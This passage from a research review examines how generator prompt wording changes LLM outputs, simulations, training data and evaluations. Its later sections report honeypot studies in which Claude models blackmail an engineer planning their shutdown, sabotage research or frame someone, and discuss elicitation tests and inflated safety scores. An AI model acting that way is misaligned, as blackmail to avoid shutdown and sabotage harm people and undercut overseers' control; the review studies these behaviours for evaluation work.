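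The interactions describe the model's score exactly, but they don't necessarily correspond to separate steps in its computation. Masking also creates inputs with missing words, which the model would rarely see in normal use. The results are therefore evidence that answers can be less secure than they look, but weaker evidence of what exactly goes wrong inside the model.

### Whether newer and larger models are steadier

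Sclar and colleagues still found large gaps between layouts when they used larger models, worked examples or models trained to follow instructions. Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models and found that all three changes reduced sensitivity. These findings are compatible because sensitivity can fall and still remain high. On Qin and colleagues' scale, 0 means that the important interactions don't change and 2 is the maximum. The least sensitive model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, and the most sensitive, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75.

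Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, were also more sensitive than models that use all their parameters for every token. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in the template may send the same question through a different part of the model. Their main conclusions held on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

In *Brittlebench*, the benefit of size depends on the kind of change. Llama 3.1 70B lost about half as many points to padding as the 8B version and about a third as many to added context. Size made little difference with word-level noise. All eight models, from Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4.5, lost between 6.49 and 9.42 points to it. A later version of the same size can also be steadier. Llama 3.3 70B lost an average of 4.23 points over the four groups of changes, compared with 5.72 for Llama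 3.1 70B.

Reasoning before answering made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues added typos, deleted short words or inserted extra spaces, then had the model answer with and without a written chain of reasoning. Its score fell by an average of 2.38 points with reasoning and 2.79 without.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to scenario writing. Eleven models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents and filled in forms. For each pair of outputs, a judge decided whether the content differed in meaning. If it did, the researchers checked whether any quality score, such as completeness or faithfulness to the source, had also changed. A model's robustness score is the percentage of pairs in which content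 and quality did not both change.

They also sent each model the same prompt twice, which gives a baseline for variation between runs. This table compares that baseline with the scores after small edits to spelling, spacing, punctuation, tone or phrasing.

| Model | Same prompt twice | After small edits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT 4.1 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 5.2 |
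| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 16.6 |
| Average of all 11 models | 94.3 | 85.5 | 8.8 |

Small edits to the prompt affected GPT 5.2, the newest OpenAI model in the test, little more than running the same prompt again. They affected Llama 3.1 8B much more. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Ministral 3 8B is as small as Llama and scored higher overall than an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. However, when the testers moved parts of the prompt around, Ministral's score fell to 78.9, while GPT 5.2's stayed at 91.2. A hospital using Ministral would need to take more care over where the reporting duty appears in the prompt.

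The trend is therefore towards steadier models, but with large exceptions, so the hospital would have to test the one it plans to use.

### When the judge has no correct answer

Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to every question. The hospital can do the same for the reporting duty, but not for qualities such as realism.

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 12,000 instructions, including requests for creative writing, and had a model rewrite each one in ten ways. Another model responded to the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in all. A judge then scored the 11 responses to each instruction from 1 to 100, without a reference answer. For creative writing, the scores within a set of 11 had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

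That figure reflects more than sensitivity to wording. Some rewrites made the instruction vaguer or added irrelevant facts around it, which may change the brief. The researchers apparently generated one response per prompt, so the figure also includes variation between runs. They also told the judge to use the whole scale and to give different scores for even subtle differences. A judge with those instructions will spread out its scores for 11 nearly equal responses, whereas it could have marked all 11 correct against a reference answer.

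Xie and colleagues also report that instructions with higher average scores had less variation, which they call a scaling law. Part of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten responses score 90 and one scores 10, the failure lowers the average from 90 to 83 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 24. Scores near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. The finding doesn't show that making a prompt more stable will improve the typical response.

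Their own experiment illustrates this. They had a program add technical terms and explicit instructions to each prompt. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.13 to 4.28, but the average score also fell, from 78.85 to 72.55. For code, variation fell and the average rose. Code usually benefits from a precise specification, while a story can suffer when the prompt specifies too much.

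Some of the added instructions also changed the task. In one example, a request to sort a list became a request to use QuickSort, which rules out other acceptable methods. The hospital could narrow its exercises in the same way by telling the generator that every attack begins with phishing. The scores might then vary less from one wording to the next, but only because the hospital had fixed a free attribute. It should therefore tighten the instructions for the reporting duty and check separately that the attacks still vary.

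## How much wording changes free-form scenarios and simulations

Researchers have mostly studied how wording affects scenarios by testing models that play a role in one, as an adviser, a townsperson or a participant in a psychology experiment. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about models that generate scenarios.

### Rewording and temperature in a military crisis

Shrivastava and colleagues compared the effects of wording and chance on free-form advice from five OpenAI and Anthropic models, all now at least two years old. Each model read about rising tension between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, then recommended a course of action to the US president. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt at temperature 1, scored how much each pair differed using their measure based on BERTScore, and averaged the 190 scores. They repeated this 20 times for each model.

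All five models gave answers that differed in much more than synonyms or word order. In one pair of answers, GPT-4 turned to the United Nations both times. But in the first it withdrew a destroyer for repairs and held back further troops, while in the second it spent $200 million on automated defences and let sailors use flares and sound cannons against militia boats.

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers wrote two alternatives for every bullet point in the prompt, then built 20 prompts by randomly choosing one of the three versions of each. Any two of these prompts share about a third of their bullet points word for word, so this is a milder test than having 20 officers describe the crisis in their own words. The four OpenAI models answered each prompt once, at temperature zero. The researchers left out Claude because Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers at that setting.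 A second set of 20 prompts combined five crises, two roles for the model and two options for the country making the decision.

Rewording alone had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.2, or less for GPT-4. Changing the crisis, role and country had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8, or about 1.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The abstract's stronger claim about rewording therefore holds only if the second set of prompts counts as equivalent and the sampling temperature is low. Shrivastava and colleagues treat those prompts as calling for the same decision, but acknowledge that a model's knowledge of each setting might affect its advice. Answers differed steadily more as temperature rose, and sampling at 0.4 or above changed the advice more than pure rewording did. All five models had a default temperature of 1.

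The match with temperature 0.2 makes sense if rewording and sampling both mostly change the output where tokens are nearly tied. Suppose only two tokens are possible. At temperature 0.2, the model picks the weaker one about 27% of the time if its score is 0.2 lower, but less than 1% of the time if its score is 1 lower. A small rewording probably shifts the scores slightly, which changes the greedy choice only where two tokens have almost equal scores.

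With only one greedy answer per wording, the experiment can't show how much wording matters at the default temperature.

### Repeated runs and added pressure in nuclear decisions

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran every prompt five times on each of eight models at temperature 1, so they could compare the effect of changing a prompt with the variation between runs of the same prompt. The models were newer and included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They again acted as advisers, but they chose from a fixed list of options and added a short rationale. Experts in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by filling in different countries and adding sentences.

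About half the scenarios concern escalation, with five options ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five runs agreed on only 43% of these prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. This may make the models seem less consistent than they are, because a model that chose its most common option 85% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on only about 44% of them. More worryingly, on 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

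The researchers shuffled the options in each of the five runs, which didn't change their meaning but could have caused some of the disagreement. The shuffling probably explains little, since models chose each position in the escalation list between 16.5% and 22.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected if position didn't matter.

The researchers also tested added pressure by inserting one sentence saying that the crisis threatened the state's survival and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share rose significantly, by 5.4 points.

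These sentences add a fact and suggest an option, so they change the prompt's meaning, and a good adviser might reasonably respond to them. Changing the country had a larger effect. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That may partly reflect real differences in policy, which the models sometimes cited. Jensen and colleagues also mention an earlier evaluation in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English. That result is harder to justify than the effect of changing the country, because the language of the reasoning shouldn't affect the right decision.

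For 42% of prompts, DeepSeek's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a test with one run per prompt could easily have missed the 8.3-point effect.

A fixed list of options can also distort the measurement. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. In arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 responses, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. A model that consistently favours conditional cooperation might switch between the two original options because neither fits. It would then look unstable in a multiple-choice test, although its free-form advice might hardly change.

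### Changes that look like rewording

In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) changed single words in the prompts for a simulated epidemic. ChatGPT played 100 residents of the small town of Dewberry Hollow. Each day, it received a prompt for each resident that listed the person's age, personality and health, along with the share of the town newly infected, and it decided whether that person would stay at home. Residents who went out met five others and could catch or spread the virus. The simulation lasted up to 50 days, and the researchers ran it five times for each version of the prompt.

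They compared the versions by their mobility curves, which plot the share of residents who go out against the previous day's share of new infections. If a new word sends more people out, infections rise, and the higher number in the next day's prompts may then keep people at home. Total infections would mix these two effects, whereas the curves compare behaviour at the same level of infection.

| Change to the simulation | Change in mobility at the same infection level |
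|---|---|
| "knows about" the virus becomes "is aware of" | −1.5 points, not significant |
| "knows about" becomes "learns about" | −10 points |
| The person works despite having enough savings, not to support themselves | +9 points |
| All residents have female names, instead of half | No change |
| All residents are called Jose or Maria | −2 points, not significant |

When 1% of the town is newly infected, the fitted curve has about 69% of residents going out if they "know about" the virus and 59% if they "learn about" it. Someone who has just heard about a virus might well be more careful. A hospital planner could also swap these verbs without noticing that the meaning changes. "The managers know that the files are locked" puts the discovery before the exercise begins, while "the managers learn that the files are locked" makes it part of the exercise.

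The researchers expected people with savings to stay at home more. The added savings clearly change the situation, but not in that way. The researchers later suggested that ChatGPT's output may have reflected an assumption that people who work without needing the money enjoy their jobs. Testers should therefore be cautious about guessing how an added detail will change the output.

The evidence that true synonyms are harmless is weak, because Williams and Hosseinichimeh tested only one pair. Their cost figures date from June 2023, so they probably used a ChatGPT model from that time. Their significance levels probably overstate the certainty, because each comparison uses only ten runs, five with each version, and the analysis treats each simulated day as a separate observation even though days in the same run affect one another.

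*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) has a similar problem because it tested data analysis, with no scenario to write or act in. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 received statistics on 127 genes and had to choose the 20 most promising for further study. Riasat used two prompts and ran each ten times at temperature zero. Each model's answers barely varied when the prompt stayed the same, but sometimes differed greatly between the two prompts. GPT-5.2's two lists had 17 genes in common, Gemini's had three and Claude's had all 20.

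The two prompts contain different instructions, though Riasat describes them as semantically equivalent while noting that they differ in emphasis. Under the first, the model should use both the size of each gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence, but under the second it should rank mainly by size and use the evidence only to break ties. Gemini's very different list could therefore be a correct response to the second prompt. The result still shows that repeated runs of one prompt can't reveal what happens when the prompt changes.

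Claude's identical lists aren't necessarily a good sign, because a model can look very robust while ignoring its instructions or data. On a prompt nearly the same as the first, none of its genes matched the reference list. In another ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

A sensitivity test should therefore include a prompt change that ought to alter the output. The hospital could add a prompt that asks for an attack through a supplier. If the generator still begins the attack with a phishing email to hospital staff, its consistent output across paraphrases is weak evidence of robustness, because it may not be following the prompt closely.

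### Paraphrases compared with other design choices

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, had models play the participants in 12 published experiments from psychology and economics. They then checked whether the simulated participants supported the same conclusions as the human ones. For each statistical test with a predicted direction, they calculated

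$$\mathrm{PAS} = h_+a_+ + h_-a_- + h_0a_0$$

Here $h_+$, $h_-$ and $h_0$ are the probabilities, given the human data, that the effect is positive, negative or absent, and the *a* terms are the same probabilities given the simulated data. The score is the probability that the two sets of data lead to the same conclusion. If the human data give a 95% chance of a positive effect and a 5% chance of none, while the simulated data give 60% and 40%, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59.

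The researchers compared four ways of describing the participants to the model: no description, an instruction to act as a human participant, added details such as age and gender, and an added life story. For two of the experiments, they also worded the version with age and gender in three ways without changing the information. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points. The anchoring experiment tests whether seeing a high or low number affects people's estimates. The other asks students how comfortable they and their peers are with drinking on campus.

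| Model | Experiment | Gap across three wordings | Gap across four descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | Anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | Campus drinking | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Campus drinking | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Wording mattered less than the choice of description in all four cases, but the comparison slightly favours that result because it covers four descriptions and only three wordings. Even if all the scores came from the same normal distribution, the gap between the highest and lowest of four scores would be about 22% wider on average than the gap for three. For Mistral Nemo on anchoring, the gap across descriptions is only 33% wider than the gap across wordings, so that case is very weak evidence that the description matters more.

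Chance also contributes to every gap, because the models ran at temperature 1. Liu and colleagues report standard errors for the average over all 12 experiments, which imply a standard error of about 4.5 points for a single experiment if all are equally uncertain. On average, the highest and lowest of three simulations with the same wording would then differ by nearly 8 points. Three of the four gaps between wordings are smaller than that. The fourth is 13.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. This check is rough, because these two experiments may be more or less precise than the rest.

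Adding information didn't reliably improve the simulation, either. Across all ten models in the main test, life stories noticeably improved agreement with 15 of the 45 human findings and worsened it with 11. Similarly, if the hospital added a long description of its wards to the brief, some parts of the exercise might improve while others got worse, and an average quality score might not change.

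One of the 12 experiments tests the effect of wording. People choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and they tend to prefer the certain outcome when researchers describe the results as gains but the gamble when researchers describe the same results as losses. Most of the simulated participants preferred the certain outcome both times, so they were less accurate because they were less sensitive to wording than people are. When a model plays a character, the hospital should therefore decide in advance whether a real person in that role would react to the phrasing.

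### What carries over to scenario generators

A model playing an adviser in the Taiwan crisis reads a long description of the situation and writes a short recommendation, whereas a scenario generator often turns a short brief into several pages. Both wording and chance may therefore affect a generator more, and we can't use the experiments with role-playing models to estimate what share of the variation in a generator's output comes from wording.

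Output seems to vary less when it is more tightly constrained. Shrivastava and colleagues added an incident to their crisis scenario in which an American ship misfires and causes Chinese casualties, then asked the models for advice again. The models' answers varied less than their answers to the opening situation, whether China called for calm or demanded more control over Taiwan. The researchers think the specific incident left fewer reasonable courses of action. By the same reasoning, a generator that fills in a detailed plan should vary less than one that invents everything from a single sentence.

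The generator in *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025), built for testing self-driving cars, imposes such limits. The user describes a traffic situation in ordinary language, and a model picks matching components from a fixed library. The library covers the road layout, signs and markings, temporary obstacles, other road users, weather and time of day, and the car under test. A program then assembles the chosen components into a simulator script. A new wording affects the scenario mainly by changing which components the model picks.

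Wording could still matter. In one example, the user describes a vehicle that reaches the end of its street, stops, and gives way to traffic on the street ahead. The user doesn't mention a stop sign, but the model adds in its explanation that such junctions often have one. If another user wrote only that the car "gives way", the model might leave out the sign, and the self-driving system would face a different test.

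This kind of generator is unusually easy to test because the components are already labelled. Researchers could write ten versions of each description, run each version several times, and count how often each component changes, without an LLM judge or a text-similarity score. Cai and colleagues report that 368 generated scenarios exposed 533 safety violations by driving systems. This shows that the scenarios are useful for finding faults, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to wording.

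Comparing such results across generators would be harder. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, found that previous reviews consistently named validation as a major challenge and pointed to the lack of standard measures of a scenario's quality and relevance. Without such measures, saying that a small change in phrasing alters a driving scenario is too vague to be useful. It could mean that a parked car is now a van, or that the pedestrian central to the test has disappeared.

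Zhou and colleagues also warn that scenarios written by a language model may read well but break physical limits, for example by giving a vehicle a path it could not follow. A wording test for driving scenarios should record separately whether the requested components are present and whether the motion is possible, because a paraphrase might leave every component unchanged but produce an impossible turn.

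In clinical cases, the most important free attributes may be the patient's name, age, sex and ethnicity, which the generator chooses unless the brief specifies them. The epidemic experiment found that residents' names had no significant effect on their behaviour, but those names were part of the input. Suppose a medical school asks for 100 cases of chest pain with each of two wordings, and the first produces 70 male patients while the second produces 50. Every case might be medically sound, yet students trained on the first set would see far fewer women with heart disease. The school would have to compare the patients across the two sets to detect this.

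## What generator prompts do to AI systems trained or tested on the scenarios

A hospital may run one exercise a year, but an AI developer may train a model on thousands. Suppose a company generates 10,000 ransomware exercises from wording A to train an AI adviser for hospital managers. Over that many exercises, chance differences between runs almost cancel out. The effect of the wording doesn't, because all the exercises share it. In the earlier example, wording contributed 4 of the total variance of 20 in the number of disabled systems. For the average of 10,000 exercises from one randomly chosen wording, the variance is

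$$\sigma_W^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{10{,}000} = 4 + \frac{16}{10{,}000} = 4.0016$$

Wording therefore accounts for 20% of the variance in a single exercise but nearly all of the variance in the average of a large training set.

A shift in the training data may not change the trained model. The adviser might learn the same rules from attacks that disable 18 systems as from attacks that disable 22. To find out, researchers have to train models on data from different prompts and compare the models. Most such experiments change what the data contain, so they mainly measure the effect of a new brief.

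### Training a model on generated dilemmas

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of generated scenarios and measured how often it then misbehaved in three *honeypots*, tests that tempt a model to do something unethical. In one, the model reads emails showing that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. The other two offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

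The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests, each with a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which an LLM judge found that the model had resisted. Training on these transcripts had surprisingly little effect.

They then added an instruction while the model was writing its responses and deleted it before training. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules. The model had resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons in those written with the instruction.

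| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, responses written under the best instruction | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Users asking for advice about their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

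In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to give a thoughtful answer. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. The model trained on this set did as well on the tests as one trained on a set 28 times as large, although the advice scenarios were much less like the tests. It also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than the models trained on the test-like dilemmas.

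The sets differed in several ways, including the kind of situation, who faces the dilemma and how the model wrote its responses, so the 28-fold saving can't be attributed to any one difference.

Kutasov and colleagues got closer to separating the causes by removing steps from the process that produced the advice set. In the full process, Claude drafts and revises a scenario and user message, then writes a response and revises it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Misbehaviour was 2% without the revision of the user message, which was within the error bars of the full process, and 19% without the revision of the response.

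In this experiment, improving the response mattered far more than polishing the scenario. If the company's adviser learns from exercises paired with model answers, checking those answers may be a better use of time than perfecting the exercises. A wrong reporting duty in an exercise could still do harm, because the model answer would probably repeat the error.

### Unused tools and a change of format

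Details that have nothing to do with the task can also affect training. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request and added definitions of tools for tasks such as searching files or sending emails. They left the requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering them. A model trained partly on these conversations improved faster on the honeypots than one trained only on the originals.

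The researchers call the improvement "small but significant" in their results, though they describe a substantial reduction in misbehaviour in their introduction. They also made the system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, longer and more varied. Some of these prompts described circumstances that would make it acceptable to help with the request. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the unused tools.

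Another comparison kept the information nearly the same and changed its format. Starting from collections of documents about Claude's constitution, Claude wrote a question for each document, with a lightly rephrased version of the document as the answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the question-and-answer versions, but the difference was less clear on open-ended questions.

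The researchers suspect that models learn facts more readily from ordinary documents because they acquired most of their knowledge that way. If so, a generator prompt that produces a dialogue instead of a report could change what a model learns, even if both contain the same facts. It might matter to the company whether the adviser reads the reporting rules in a policy document or in a conversation between managers.

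### Twelve ways to rewrite a web page

Developers also use generators to rewrite web pages for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of general text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared prompts for this task in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* In the main comparison, a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrote the same collection of educational web pages under each prompt. The researchers then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of rewritten and original text and tested it on 12 benchmarks.

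| What the prompt asked for | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| A mathematics problem with a solution | 15.31 |
| A table with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| A list of frequently asked questions | 14.45 |
| A tutorial | 14.30 |
| *Web text without rewriting (the DCLM collection)* | *13.77* |
| A continuation of the text | 13.73 |
| An expert's improved version | 13.72 |
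| A condensed version | 13.17 |
| A paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| A list of facts | 13.11 |
| A summary | 13.01 |
| A textbook-style passage containing only useful knowledge | 11.81 |

The gap between the best and worst prompts is 3.5 points. To see how much scores vary by chance, the researchers repeated the training on data from the table prompt, using different random starting values and data orders. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.16 to 0.20 points, depending on the size of the trained model. If 0.2 is typical, two single training runs on equally good data would differ by more than about 0.55 points one time in twenty. The 3.5-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the mathematics prompt's lead over the table prompt could be.

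These prompts ask for different kinds of text, so the table doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. The condensed version and the Wikipedia-style paraphrase may be the closest in purpose, since both restate the page in clear prose, and their scores differ by only 0.03. The textbook-style prompt also asks for clear prose, but it tells the generator to ignore anything without useful facts, and its score is more than a point lower. This pattern is consistent with what a prompt asks for mattering more than how it is worded, but three prompts are too few to establish that.

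An average score can also hide that a prompt improves results on one test and worsens them on another. Compared with DCLM, the mathematics prompt raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, from 42.56 to 53.81. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests common sense about what happens next, from 9.25 to 7.68.

Mixing original text into the training data made the choice of prompt less important. When the researchers trained models only on rewritten text, scores for the mathematics, table, question-list and tutorial prompts ranged from 12.32 to 15.20, a gap of 2.88 points. When half the text was original, the gap was 1.01 points. The company could reduce its dependence on one wording by including exercises written by people, if it has enough of them.

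### Correcting only the typos

In its web account of the project, Hugging Face, where most of these researchers work, describes a test much closer to a change of wording. The prompt that asks for an expert's improved version came from an earlier research group and contained several typos and grammatical errors. The researchers corrected them, generated data with both versions, and trained models on each dataset. They found no harm from the errors. When the 1B model did the rewriting, the original prompt gave slightly better results.

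This is direct evidence that a meaning-preserving change to a generator's prompt can leave the trained model's performance almost unchanged. But the test covered only one prompt and the particular errors in it, and didn't try paraphrases or a new layout. It also measured performance only on general benchmarks, which could stay the same while the model's behaviour in a particular kind of situation changed.

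Each rewriting request also includes a web page that determines most of the content, so the wording of the prompt can affect the output less than it can in a scenario brief. The company can't assume its own prompt is safe to reword just because a few typos in a rewriting prompt made little difference.

### When consistent output teaches less

The generator that follows its instructions most reliably doesn't always produce the best training data. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 mathematics problems from each of six small generators. Models trained on SmolLM2's data scored higher than those trained on Qwen 3's, even though SmolLM2 got only 57.3% of its equations right and 23% of its outputs contained no digits. Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right, and nearly all its outputs contained some mathematics.

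The researchers attribute this to *template collapse*, in which a generator keeps producing text with the same structure. Of Qwen's 10,000 outputs, 7,619 began with the same ten characters. Qwen's outputs had only 40 different openings, while SmolLM2's had 1,897.

Variety in openings can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3's text had 1,857 different openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2's, while Falcon 3's had only 476. But across the four structured prompts, models trained on Falcon's data averaged higher than those trained on Gemma's on all 12 benchmarks. Hugging Face also found that mixing prompts, generators or both gave no significant gain over the best single configuration. Some other property of SmolLM2's text may have helped, or the useful kind of variety may not show in the first ten characters.

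Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, controlled diversity directly. They generated data for fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a narrower task. One task was to answer questions about long texts. To make that data less diverse, they replaced some of the generated questions with paraphrases of others. The second task was to complete short stories, and there they changed the number of topics available to the generator. They measured diversity as

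$$\text{Distinct-5} = \frac{\text{number of different five-word sequences}}{\text{total number of five-word sequences}}$$

They created seven levels of diversity and trained three models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters. On both tasks, more diverse data led to better predictions of human-written test examples. But models trained only on generated data always did worse than models trained on human-written data.

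Zhu and colleagues are more cautious about adding generated data where human examples are scarce. They conclude that moderately diverse data can help if it closely resembles the human data, but that highly diverse data can do harm. Diversity and resemblance may be hard to separate. In the story task, the statistical distance between generated and human stories grew from 2.45 to 3.02 as diversity rose from the lowest to the highest level, though for the question-answering data the distance stayed at about 0.01 or below.

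Twenty paraphrases of one phishing exercise would give the company little variety. Exercises with different attack routes, hospitals and decisions should teach the adviser more. But if the company keeps asking for novelty, it may end up with attacks that no hospital is likely to face.

### Finding differences without full training runs

The experiments on rewritten web pages used from eight days of processor time for the smallest run to more than 15 months for the largest. Scoring the generated text and using the scores to predict how well a model would learn from it would take much less computation.

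Hugging Face tested this with two programs that developers use to select good web pages. Across 90 experiments, the best predictor of overall performance was how much rewriting raised a page's score from one of the programs, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The other program's score for the rewritten text was no better than guessing, with a correlation of −0.08. Wordings A and B may therefore not be equally good for training, even if an LLM judge gives their exercises similar ratings.

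Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, propose a way to compare generated datasets by observing how a small model learns from each example. If $p_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label *y* for text *x* at training step *t*, the example's confidence over *T* steps is

$$\gamma(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y\mid x)$$

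They also calculate how much this probability varies during training and how often the model's top choice is correct. Examples with little variation are easy to learn if confidence is high and hard if it is low. The researchers apply the method to data from four generator prompts. One gives basic instructions, another adds two examples, a third adds examples of different difficulty, and the last explicitly asks for ambiguous cases.

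The company could label each exercise by whether the hospital must report the incident, then train a small model on exercises from each wording. If confidence were much lower on the exercises from wording B, those exercises might be harder, or more of their labels might be wrong. Similar results wouldn't show that a model learns the same thing from both sets, because two different rules can be equally easy to learn.

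The method also starts by removing near-duplicates, which makes the remaining examples easier to compare but can hide one of the main effects of a prompt. If wording A produced 4,000 near-copies and wording B only 500, the company would want to know that before discarding them.

### Instructions that stay in the training prompts

Keeping or removing a single sentence in the prompt during training can change what a model learns. Developers use this deliberately in *inoculation prompting*. Suppose some of the adviser's training answers flatter the managers. The company could add "Flatter the user" to those prompts during training and leave it out when hospitals use the adviser. The model then tends to learn flattery as a response to that instruction, so it flatters less without it.

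The protection can fail if the model has linked flattery to the instruction, because a prompt that resembles the instruction can then bring the flattery back. A manager who asks the adviser to be encouraging might get more flattery than the company saw in its tests, so the company should test the adviser with similar requests as well as ordinary ones.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried reversing this technique. They took responses in which the model behaved well and added an instruction before them telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This instruction normally makes misbehaviour more common, but they report that training on these examples reduced misbehaviour by more. The model may have learned to behave well even under pressure to misbehave.

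In their more successful test-like dilemmas, the added instruction encouraged good behaviour, and the researchers removed it before training so that the model would learn to behave that way without being told. Anyone comparing generator prompts for training data therefore needs to record both the prompt that produced each response and the prompt the model saw during training.

### Scenarios that test a model

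A test generator's prompt can change the measured result even when the model under test stays the same. Bloom, the test generator that Gupta and colleagues built, has four stages: understanding the behaviour, inventing scenarios, acting them out with the model under test, and judging the conversations. Its main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

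A different description can change the scenarios, a different model acting them out can apply more pressure, and a different judge can raise a conversation's score from 6 to 7. The same model can therefore have a rate of 20% under one configuration and 40% under another, so Gupta and colleagues want researchers to cite the full seed configuration with each result.

A setting can affect how reliable the measured rate is even if it leaves the expected rate unchanged. Suppose half of all possible scenarios always draw out a behaviour and the other half never do. With 50 independent scenarios, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With Bloom's diversity set to 0.2, the 50 scenarios are ten basic ones and four variations of each. If every variation gives the same result as its original, the standard deviation rises to about 16 points.

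Gupta and colleagues show the spread of their elicitation rates across three repetitions, which are enough for only a rough estimate. If the rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to six times it. To learn how much the wording of the behaviour's description matters, researchers would have to write several descriptions and repeat the test with each.

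The name a scenario gives the AI can affect how often it misbehaves. In a research-sabotage test, Kutasov and colleagues called the AI either Claude or a randomly chosen name, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under the random names. They think the model then drew less on its safety training, which had taught it how Claude behaves, and more on the fictional AIs in its training data. Tests from a generator that usually calls the AI "Claude" could therefore show a much lower rate of misbehaviour than tests from one that invents a name, even if both generators are given the same description of the behaviour.

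Test results can also look too good when the training scenarios resemble the test scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. A company that uses one generator for both training and testing could unintentionally inflate its test results in the same way.

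The company could check for this by training one adviser on exercises from wording A and another on exercises from wording B, then testing both on new exercises from each wording. Suppose the first adviser makes the right reporting decision in 95% of exercises from A and 85% of those from B, while the second gets 86% and 94%. Each does best on exercises from its own wording, so each has probably learned something specific to how the generator writes when given that prompt. The company would need to repeat the training several times to rule out chance, and lawyers would have to check the exercises' answers so that mistakes in them weren't counted as the adviser's. If both advisers did equally well on both sets, and on exercises written by people, the choice between these two wordings would matter little for reporting decisions.

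## Whether expert review and learner results can replace robustness tests

The hospital could pay experts to review each exercise instead of testing prompts, but this works only if reviewers reliably catch the faults that matter and those faults are visible in a single exercise. Most of the evidence on both points comes from medical education.

### What reviewers catch and miss

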